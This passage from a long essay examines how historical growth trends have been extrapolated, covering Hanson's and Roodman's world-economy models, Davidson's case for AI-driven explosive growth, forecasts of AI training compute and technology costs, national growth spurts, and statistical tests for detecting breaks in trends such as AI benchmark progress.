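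Hanson then estimated how fast the economy would grow after another transition. The farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. He also included the earlier evolution of larger animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times as slowly as the hunting economy grew. If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this estimate "remarkably precise".

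The precision comes almost entirely from the brain-size data, which he admitted are not directly comparable because brain size is not economic output. If the speed-up factors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% range for the next factor based on the two economic transitions alone runs from no speed-up to about 40,000. Adding the brain-size data narrows the range to between about 50 and 650, which implies a doubling time between half a week and seven weeks.

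The forecast also starts from a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has never had. When Hanson wrote, the actual doubling time was about 15 years, which he attributed to the economy being in the middle of a slow transition. If he was right, growth should have kept rising, and his fitted formula implies that world output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. According to Roodman's figures, it only doubled. If the calculation uses this 19-year doubling time instead, the speed-up from farming is about 48-fold and the next doubling time is about five months.

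Hanson's alternative model adds four exponentials together and fits almost as well as his preferred one, with an average error of 1.8%. It implies that the next growth mode could have a doubling time of anything from 0.05 to 4 years. The possible starting dates are 1963, 2032 and 2066, or 2162 if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode. The preferred model gives 1976 and 1996, both already past, or 2072 if brain growth counts. Hanson also refitted both models using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, but the preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. He concluded that such models are worse at predicting timing than growth rates. Neither model does well after 2000, when the simple sum also overshoots.

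The record supports only the weaker claim that growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and it does not rule out a third time. If that happened the way Hanson describes, there would be very little warning. In one of his illustrations, a new mode raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next. Within six years of that, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

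### Whether the ancient data can settle the question

One accelerating curve and a series of growth modes look much the same over recent centuries. With a = 0.094, Hanson's formula makes the shift to industry so gradual that growth rises from about 0.1% in 1400 to 0.5% in 1700, 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000. On a graph, this would be easy to mistake for a hyperbola.

Hanson's and Roodman's models differ in the farming era. Between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, Hanson's growth rate stays at a little under 0.08% a year, while Roodman's rises from 0.04% to 0.17%. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the growth rate stayed constant or rose about fivefold. But if an estimate at one end of a thousand-year interval is wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate for that interval is wrong by 0.07 percentage points, almost as large as Hanson's rate itself.

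Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates for most of the period before 1500 are too close to guesswork to show that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy. He thought the record fit at least as well with a few distinct changes, the largest of them around the Industrial Revolution.

Some of the data rests on real evidence. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, and Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used population series, as saying they had not just "pulled numbers out of the sky", though they added, "Well, not often." Roodman also left out everything before 10,000 BCE, where the figures are most conjectural. This helps less than it might, because the output series depends on the population series. Output for 10,000 BCE is calculated as 4 million people times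 $400 each. A model that fits ancient population well therefore gains almost no further support from fitting ancient output well.

A better reply is that the acceleration does not depend on ancient data. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth has risen substantially over the past 300 years alone, and that long series of output per person for the United States, England and France also show this rise. This rules out the idea that bad data created the acceleration. But it does not answer Garfinkel's main point, because a single slow transition to industry would also make growth rise for 300 years.

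Population figures partly support his reading. The hyperbola in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* fits the period after 1700 but not earlier history, and yearly population growth quadrupled near 1693. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a different method and also puts the start of the Industrial Revolution at about 1700. At least one break therefore seems more likely than a single smooth curve, though the evidence for the farming era is too poor to show whether growth was flat before that break.

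### The demographic transition as the end of a regime

Whether growth accelerated along one curve or through several modes, it stopped accelerating in the countries with the highest output per person (the economic frontier). Output per person there has grown at roughly 2% a year since about 1900. Davidson set out to explain both the acceleration and the steady growth after it with one model.

His explanation is the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow richer, which he dates to about 1880 in the frontier countries. Kremer's loop operated until then, but afterwards higher output no longer produced more people. Capital and technology still grew with output, but this feedback alone was not enough to keep growth accelerating, and the frontier countries settled onto a balanced growth path.

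In one theory that Roodman summarises, better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on schooling each of them. In economic models that include this choice, technological progress eventually ends the population growth that had sustained it. Davidson attempts less, taking the transition as a historical fact and working out its consequences.

The loop broke at very different times in different places. Family size was already falling in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century, but world population growth kept rising until 1968 because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in poorer countries while birth rates there stayed high. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve to world totals about 80 years after the loop had broken in the richest countries. An economist who looked at those countries separately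 in 1960 would have had some reason to doubt the hyperbola, even though it still fitted the world totals.

How sudden the change was depends partly on how one defines it. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, considered whether it was a phase transition, like water freezing, or a gradual crossover. The world population growth rate took about fifty years to fall by half, which looks gradual, but the turn from rising to falling growth rates, which made the forecast fail, took much less time.

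### What changes if AI restores the link

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between ideas and output. If AI systems can replace people in both producing goods and doing research, more ideas lead to more output, which pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas. The earlier loop accelerated growth, so he thinks we should expect this one to do so by default. He defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year.

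Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends heavily on what "replace" means. If research effort grows in line with output, self-sustaining acceleration requires the return to research to be larger than the share of output due to inputs that do not grow with output. In Kremer's model that input was land, with a share of one third in the example above. The shares below are rough, and the last column uses the return of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern United States.

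| Situation | Inputs that do not grow with output | Their share | Is a return of 0.32 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | Land | about 1/3 | Borderline |
| Since the transition | Land and labour | about 2/3 | No |
| AI replaces people in research only | Land and labour | about 2/3 | No |
| AI replaces people everywhere | Natural resources | 5–10% | Yes |

If AI replaces people everywhere, even a sharp fall in research productivity would not prevent acceleration. Roodman reaches a similar result with a model in which people, capital and skills all grow with output and natural resources have a share of one tenth. Growth in that model is unstable unless φ is below −9, and he estimates φ at about −3 from Bloom and colleagues' data. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore a weak argument against explosive growth under full replacement, but a strong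 one if people still do most of the work outside research, because the return then falls well short of what acceleration requires.

The shares are constants too, but AI could change them. If a few tasks still need people, those tasks may take a growing share of spending as everything else becomes cheaper, which would raise the return needed for acceleration. Davidson lists this bottleneck among the objections to his view, and it is probably the most serious. Economists dispute how fast output will grow partly because they disagree about how large the bottleneck is.

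The account also has gaps in its explanation of the past. If growth was steady because a growing number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, slower population growth should eventually have slowed it. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Rising schooling and a rising share of people in research could explain this, as Charles Jones argues, but then the steady growth was partly luck. The model can also be tested on only one world history, in which the loop ran once and broke once, and Davidson knew about both when he chose the model. No one has yet observed how growth changes when an input rejoins the loop.

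Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. For near-term forecasts, he gives more weight to the past 150 years because the data are better and more recent. For longer horizons, he gives more weight to the acceleration that came before. He also finds stagnation highly plausible. If AI does not take over the role that population once played, the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth fades, and in the same model, growth in output per person then falls below 2%.

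## How forecasts of technology and national growth fared when trends changed

A model of world growth can be tested against only one history, while technologies and countries provide many. Their records are shorter but more reliable, and enough time has passed to compare many extrapolations with what happened next.

### Computing power used to train AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer's computers perform to train an AI model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated it for a small set of prominent systems. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017. The fitted trend doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI wrote that no one could tell from past trends how long this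 one would last, but that it would be a mistake to feel sure it would soon stop.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the exercise with 123 systems and divided the history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. It then began doubling about every six months as deep learning spread. In late 2015, large companies began training a separate group of very large models, whose training compute was about a hundred times that of the rest but grew more slowly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

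These doubling times may look similar, but after five years they lead to very different places.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 205,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 7-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67-fold |
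| Epoch AI, leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 3,000-fold |

OpenAI's trend therefore overshoots by a factor of about 70 if compute grows at Epoch AI's rate, and by about 3,000 if it grows at the rate for very large models. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with GPT-4 suggests that the second figure is more accurate for the years right after 2018. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, which is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Extending OpenAI's trend from there to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives 9 × 10^28. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, about 4,000 times less. Training compute had grown 135-fold in those five and a half years, doubling about every nine months. Part of the error comes from starting with AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its time.

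Much of the rest probably comes from fitting one trend line to data that contain a jump. Sevilla and colleagues note that OpenAI's analysis used only 15 systems and assumed a single trend, although the data included the sudden arrival of very large models. If that arrival multiplied compute by 100 once, the remaining growth between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero was 3,000-fold in about five years, a doubling time of 5.2 months, which is close to the rate for ordinary models. A forecaster who mistakes a one-time jump for faster growth assumes that such jumps will keep happening.

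Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. They picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. The group has fewer than 20 models, and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months, so its slower growth could be noise.

The opposite mistake came soon afterwards, when the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth in compute had stalled. Lyzhov noted that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov's data implied a doubling time of more than two years. At that rate, the largest model in early 2025 would have used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-3. But Grok-3, which Epoch AI says xAI released in February 2025, used about 2,000 times as much. A forecast that extrapolated the stall would have been too low by a factor of about 400.

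OpenAI's post contained enough information to show that a 3.4-month doubling time could not last long. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers paying for more chips to use in parallel. It concluded that absolute limits were far away because the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. That gap was large in dollars, but if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a 3.4-month doubling time requires spending to grow about eightfold a year. At that rate, the hardware for a single training run would go from $5 million to a trillion dollars in under six years.

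*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated the cost in this way. According to Sevilla and colleagues, it concluded that the growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. It was right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year.

### Forecasting costs from past data only

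One famous forecast is weak evidence of how reliable extrapolation is in general. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and polyester. From every possible past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the data available by then, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

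Their model is a random walk with drift:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

The forecaster estimates the average yearly change from the last few years and extends it from the latest cost. In an ordinary trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because costs return to the line. In a random walk they don't, so shocks accumulate. If the forecaster uses m past yearly changes to look h years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

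h + h²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. They are equal when h equals m, so a forecaster who uses five years of data to look five years ahead, roughly as in extending OpenAI's trend, should expect as much squared error from misjudging the trend as from future shocks. At longer horizons, misjudging the trend contributes more. With five yearly changes, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. With 16 yearly changes, the error at 20 years is about a third smaller than with five.

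Forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but mean squared errors were about twice what it implied for independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correlation between one year's shock and the next. Beyond about 11 years, there was also some sign of bias, with progress a little slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. If trends had changed often, older data would have been misleading, and dropping it would have improved the forecasts. Fewer than a third of the records were long enough to test more than 16 changes. Farmer and Lafond conclude that trends do break, but that the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

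The price of solar panels shows why forecasting from a short record is risky. It departed from its long downward trend for several years early this century, but by 2013 a watt of capacity cost $0.82, down from about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars). A forecaster who used only those unusual years would have missed most of the later fall. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that they would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

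The cost of nuclear power in the United States, by contrast, generally rose two- or threefold, and experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. However, nuclear power is not among the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Most of the remaining technologies are chemicals, and many of their price series stop around 1972, just before the first oil shock raised the cost of their raw materials. Each forecast uses only data available at the time, but the sample probably contains fewer breaks in trend than a forecaster would meet in practice.

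Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable. Across the sample, faster cost declines were strongly correlated with larger yearly shocks. Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year and milk prices by 2%, and the typical shock was 24% for transistors and 2% for milk. This is a reason for wide error bars on AI trends, which are faster than almost anything in the sample.

### Moore's law as a succession of methods

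Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and the revised forecast held for about four decades. People predicted the end of the trend many times, usually because they could see a physical limit to the manufacturing method of the day.

People who predicted the end of Moore's law were often right about the limits of a particular method. In the mid-2000s, when shrinking transistors no longer allowed much higher clock speeds, chipmakers put several processors on one chip. They later changed the insulating materials, built transistors upwards as fins and used light of much shorter wavelength to print circuits. The trend in transistor numbers survived because manufacturers replaced each method before its limits stopped progress. Bloom and colleagues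 found that the research effort this required rose 18-fold.

In OpenAI's account of training compute, what looks like one straight line on a logarithmic graph was also a series of separate solutions. Before 2012, researchers seldom used graphics chips for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from training on one to eight of them, and from 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100. Adding more chips then brought diminishing returns, until larger batches of data, new search methods and specialised chips raised the limit again.

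Such a trend is hard to forecast. An engineer who knows the current method well can see why it must reach a limit but not what will replace it, while someone who only extends the line implicitly assumes that a replacement will always arrive on time. Extending the line worked better for Moore's law for decades, though Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing improved faster than exponentially over longer periods. If so, a constant rate is only an approximation for spans of 50 years or less.

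Progress can also be uneven when the average rate is steady. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A forecast that extended the trend from either half of that period would have been badly wrong.

### Countries that grow fast

National economies change pace often. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) found more than 80 sharp rises in growth since the 1950s that lasted at least eight years. These accelerations tended to coincide with higher investment, more trade and a cheaper currency, and economic reform made a lasting acceleration more likely. But even a statistically significant predictor can be of little use to a forecaster. Most reforms produced no acceleration, and the vast majority of accelerations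 had no connection with the factors that economists normally use to explain growth.

The end of fast growth is easier to predict, at least on average. Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how much of a country's lead or lag in growth carries over from one decade to the next. The coefficient, which would be 0 if none carried over and 1 if all of it did, was between 0.2 and 0.4. A country that grows four percentage points faster than average in one decade should therefore grow about one point faster than average in the next. Past growth explained at most 13% of the variation in the following decade's growth.

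They also studied 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, but this figure needs caution because the method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years and seven of the 28 were still under way. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 gave way to slower growth. The exceptions were South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Median growth after the episodes was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. Brazil, which grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, slightly below the 6% threshold, then did not grow at all for 22 years.

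Professional forecasters expect a country's growth lead to shrink, but by too little. In the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–2018, about 48% of a country's earlier lead carried over, compared with about 26% in comparable historical data.

Pritchett and Summers applied their regressions to China, where income per person had grown by 9.7% a year in the 2000s. They predicted growth of 5.0% a year for 2013–2023, and the actual rate was between 5% and 6%, according to official statistics. For India they predicted 4.2%, against an earlier rate of 6.0%, and actual growth was about 5%. Their forecast was far better than extrapolation for China and slightly better for India, though both countries grew faster than predicted.

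This also helps explain why some very long extrapolations succeed. Extending Denmark's growth rate before the First World War, 1.9% a year, would have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within 1%. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so extending its trend and assuming a return to the average produced the same forecast. The US forecast from 1929 that Jones described was accurate for much the same reason.

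Regression to the mean is harder to apply to AI or the world economy than to China. China's growth fell towards a rate already typical of many other countries, and part of its earlier fast growth came from adopting technology that existed elsewhere. The world economy has no similar group to be compared with. Its own past average is a poor substitute, because world growth in the twentieth century was many times higher than in any century before 1800 and did not fall back.

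### Kurzweil's missing acceleration

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil instead expected growth to accelerate. In an essay of January 2001, he wrote that policymakers regarded growth of 3.5% a year as the safe limit for the US economy, but that the economy could safely grow faster and its underlying growth rate would keep rising. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes this to mean growth of at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. Kurzweil was not quite so definite, but a steadily rising growth rate should eventually have passed that level.

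US growth between 2002 and 2024 fell short of Kurzweil's expectations. It averaged about 2.2% and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be short and shallow, but the one that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

In a 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss most of the value of free digital products. He estimated that Americans' time on social media was worth more than $1 trillion a year around 2019, but added only about $36 billion in advertising revenue to measured output. Even if that estimate is right, the missing value is too small to raise annual growth to 3.5%, which would take another 1.3 percentage points. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US output in 2019, and spreading it over the years since 2002 adds roughly 0.3 points to annual growth.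 FAI adds that if the gains from AI also go unmeasured, they won't appear as taxable income either.

Computing became far cheaper and more powerful over those two decades, much as Kurzweil expected, but he was wrong about the link between computing and the rest of the economy.

### Why some errors were so much larger

The three overestimates below look very different when measured by the final level, but less so when measured by the growth rate.

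| Extrapolation | Expected growth | Actual growth | Final level too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training compute, late 2017 to early 2023 | Doubling every 3.4 months | Doubling every 9.2 months | about 4,000-fold |
| China's income per person, 2013–2023, at its earlier rate | 9.7% a year | about 5.6% a year | about 1.5-fold |
| US output, 2002–2024, at Kurzweil's minimum | 3.5% a year | about 2.2% a year | about 1.3-fold |

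The expected growth rate was 2.7 times the actual rate for compute, 1.7 times for China and 1.6 times for the United States. Most of the difference in the final column comes from compounding, because the compute forecast covered 19 doublings and the other two covered little more than one each. In any forecast of AI progress, a modest error in the growth rate likewise becomes a huge error in the level within a few years.

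Compute also had the largest error in the growth rate. That error was avoidable, because the trend depended on spending growing about eightfold a year, which could not continue for long. Von Foerster's population forecast relied on an even more extreme assumption, that population growth would keep speeding up. Moore's law required much less, since chip research grew by under 7% a year, which an expanding industry could sustain for decades.

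A forecaster can know that an input cannot keep growing without knowing when it will stop or how far growth will then fall. Lyzhov's data suggested that the rise in compute was almost over, but it soon resumed. By 2013, China's boom had outlasted nearly every comparable episode, yet the country grew for another decade at more than twice the world average.

The current trend in training compute may also change. The leading language models use five times as much each year, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Longer training runs make up much of the difference. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to them, but thinks runs may stop getting longer after 2027. Until then, the largest run's share of the world's new chips needs to grow by less than a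 fifth each year. After that, the share would have to double every year, or growth in training compute would fall towards 2.5-fold. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers still use a minority of the world's AI computing power, so they can increase their share, but perhaps only for a few years.

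## Statistical tests for a change in trend

A brief pause in the growth of training compute led Alex Lyzhov to expect a lasting slowdown. The real slowdown in population growth took about twenty years to show in the level of population. Statistical tests can reduce both kinds of error, false alarms and late detection. The basic idea is to compare how well one trend and two trends fit the same data, and to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference in fit that large.

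### The Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow published the simplest version in 1960, for a break at a known date. Suppose an analyst has 30 observations and a reason, independent of the data, to suspect a change after the 20th. The analyst fits one straight line to all 30 and adds up the squared errors, which come to 140. Separate lines for the first 20 and the last 10 bring the total down to 100. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst needs to know whether the improvement is larger than luck would explain. The test statistic, which Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out step by step, is

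F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors with one line and with two, and n is the number of observations. The level and the slope may both change at the break, so k is 2. The two lines have four constants in total, so m is 4. F is (40/2) / (100/26), or 5.2. If the trend never changed and the errors are independent, F exceeds 3.4 only 5% of the time, so an analyst who got 5.2 would report a break.

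### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date beforehand. Also in 1960, Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and taking the largest value. The largest of many values is more likely than a single value to be high by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived these thresholds for a wide class of models.

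If only one constant may change, the change must be at least 1.95 times its standard error to count as evidence of a break when the date is known, and 2.95 times when the analyst searches the middle 70% of dates, according to the corrected table in Andrews (2003). The increase is modest because neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so searching 100 dates gives far fewer than 100 separate chances of a false positive. If two constants may change, searching raises the threshold for F from 3.0 to 5.9, so the F of 5.2 in the example is no longer evidence of a break.

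Even these thresholds can be too low. Many economists believed that US growth had changed trend after the war, and they most often dated the change to the 1973 oil shock. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, tested 158 quarters of data and found that F passed the textbook threshold of 3.1 at five peaks, in 1950, 1965, 1973, 1980 and 1981. Christiano then simulated 1,000 series with an unbroken trend, and could find a "break" in almost all of them with conventional methods. Based on these simulations, the threshold rose to 5.5 for a date fixed in advance near the middle of the series, and to 10.2 for the date with the largest F. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, and a series with an unbroken trend would produce a value at least that high more than 40% of the time.

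Short records add to the problem. For US output from 1960 to 2011, Hansen got a p-value of 0.008 from the large-sample theory, which is strong evidence of a break. But a simulation designed for the actual sample gave 0.106, which is too high to be strong evidence.

Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of dates from the search, because a line fitted to only a few points is unreliable. This makes the search weak at finding recent breaks, which are the ones forecasters most need to find. For example, if 30 models came out before a break, the true date is excluded until six more have come out after it.

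### Several breaks, and other ways to compare trends

If a trend changes twice, a search for a single break can miss both changes. The price of solar panels, for example, left its downward trend for several years and then returned to it, which a single break describes poorly. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for such cases in the late 1990s. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that the analyst first chooses a number of breaks and then finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. With 100 observations, there are more than 150,000 ways to place three breaks, but they all use segments from the same set of 5,050. The method calculates the error of each segment once and then finds the best combination.

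To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend first testing whether there are any, allowing for a maximum of about five. The analyst then checks whether one more break, in any segment, would reduce the error by more than chance would, and stops when it wouldn't. Starting with a test for a single break often ends the search too early. Locating breaks one at a time works for many relationships, but not for breaks in a linear trend.

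The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead gives each model a score, and lower is better:

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + p · ln(n)

S is the squared error and p is the number of fitted constants, so the second term penalises complexity. In the example with 30 observations, fitting a second line lowers the first term by 10.1, while each extra constant adds 3.4 to the second. If the analyst counts only the new level and slope as extra constants, the penalty rises by 6.8 and the model with the break scores better. If the analyst also counts the break date, the penalty rises by 10.2 and the single line scores slightly better. Casini and Perron cite simulations in which Bai and Perron's tests chose the number of breaks better than criteria of this kind did.

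Analysts can also judge trends by how well they predict held-back data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and measures their errors over the next six months. It then adds one observation, refits the curves and repeats. Fitting noise doesn't improve a flexible curve's predictions, because the noise doesn't continue. But a recent break leaves few later observations to predict, and hindsight can still affect the choice of curves. For example, one of Epoch AI's candidates has separate lines for models that reason at length before answering and for all others, a split nobody would have proposed before reasoning models existed.

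### A jump, a new slope or continuing acceleration

A test may show that a single straight line no longer fits the data without showing what kind of change occurred. *Nonstationarity II*, a textbook chapter, notes that Quandt's test also signals a break when a relationship changes gradually. The shape of the change matters more for a forecast than its date. A single improvement in training methods might produce a jump in level without changing the pace. A permanently faster pace is a one-time increase in slope, while a self-sustaining feedback loop would make the slope keep rising.

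Suppose a capability score has risen 15 points a year, a new model appears every two months, and models' scores typically differ from the trend by 2 points. The table shows how far the score would be above the old trend after each of three possible breaks.

| Months after the break | Jump of 5 points | Slope doubles to 30 | Slope rises by 60 each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
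| 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 24 | 5 | 30 | 120 |

Three models with a scatter of 2 points can't reliably separate these columns, especially if the date of the break is also uncertain, though the forecasts differ by more than 100 points after two years. Other patterns are also possible. In the semi-endogenous model, for example, a sudden rise in research effort makes growth rise sharply and then fade, which would look like acceleration at first and eventually like a jump.

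### How soon a doubled slope would show

Suppose the slope really does double, from 15 to 30 points a year. The analyst treats the old slope as known and fits a new line, with its own level, to the models released since the break. The standard error of the new slope is

2 / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

with dates in years. It falls quickly, because each new model adds an observation and also lengthens the period. The last two columns give the chance that the estimated change passes each threshold.

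| Models since the break | Standard error of the new slope | True change in standard errors | Chance of detection, date known (1.96) | Chance of detection, date searched for (2.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 42% | 12% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 98% | 84% |

Four models would probably be enough if the date of the change were known, but with an unknown date the test would more often than not be inconclusive, and the analyst would have to wait for a fifth model. The last column is only a rough guide, because Andrews's threshold assumes that the explanatory variables do not trend, and calendar time does.

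The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the analyst has to estimate the old line and allow for a jump in level. If the analyst knew the old line exactly and could rule out a jump, two new models would give the standard error of 5.4 that otherwise takes four. The second is that each model's error is independent of the last. In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, shocks accumulate instead, so a run of favorable shocks looks just like a steeper slope. If each two-month step had a random error of 2 points, it would take ten new models, or twenty months, to reach a standard error of 3.8.

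Faster detection is possible, but with more false alarms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simulated benchmark results in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their method fits a line with one bend and raises an alarm if the second slope is sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag cases for investigation.

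An unknown date also makes the new slope harder to measure. An analyst might find the best-fitting date and then treat it as known, but if that date is too early, the new period includes some old data and the estimated slope mixes the two regimes. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, find that a test meant to reject a true value 5% of the time can reject it about 29% of the time when the date is treated as known. Raising the threshold for every test would correct this, but it would have to rise from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.9, which would hide most real changes. They instead propose a test that is strict only when the evidence for a large break is weak. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, choose the date again in each resample of their data, which widens their interval for the recent doubling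 time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

### Where false breaks come from

These calculations assume that the score measures the same thing throughout. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmark results depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power the model may use to answer. If testers start giving models better tools, all later scores rise, and the series jumps even if the models themselves have not improved. Casini and Perron also note that tests for a change in trend can give badly wrong results when the variance of the errors changes but the trend does not.

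Even an unchanged test can misrepresent the pace of progress, because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Ho and colleagues model the score as an S-shaped function of ability. If ability rises in equal steps, such a function gives scores of about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gain per step rises from 7 points to 23 and falls back to 7, so an analyst could find an acceleration and then a slowdown even though ability rose steadily. Combining easy and hard tests on one scale reduces this problem, but the result can still depend on what is measured. Jaffe and Sherburn find a clear break in how much computing power AI systems need to match experts, but no significant break in the quality of their final results.

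The data also include only the models that companies chose to release. Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. If companies' best internal models improve by 15 points a year and companies release a model every six months, the best public model is on average three months, or 3.75 points, behind. With a release every two months, it is one month, or 1.25 points, behind. Moving to the faster schedule therefore gives the average public score a one-time gain of 2.5 points, even if the underlying pace stays the same. Epoch AI guards against this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models and by checking its results on several versions of the data. Testing more models can also look like faster progress, since the best of twenty noisy scores is usually higher than the best of five.

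The hardest source of error to correct is the analyst's own knowledge of the data. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) observes that a break at the 1973 oil shock seems plausible because everyone knows that slower growth followed. An analyst who tests only that date has already searched the others by eye. To correct for this, Christiano simulated several rules for choosing the break date and found that the right threshold for the test depended heavily on the rule, which few analysts could state exactly. The same problem arises when testing for a break at the release of any AI model that became famous because progress seemed to speed up afterward. Analysts can avoid it by fixing the date in advance or by using a prediction published before the data came in.

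### England's break of 1600

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the start of productivity growth in England, using wages and population since 1250. With a fixed amount of land, more workers produce less each, so they write

log wage = constant + log productivity − α · log population

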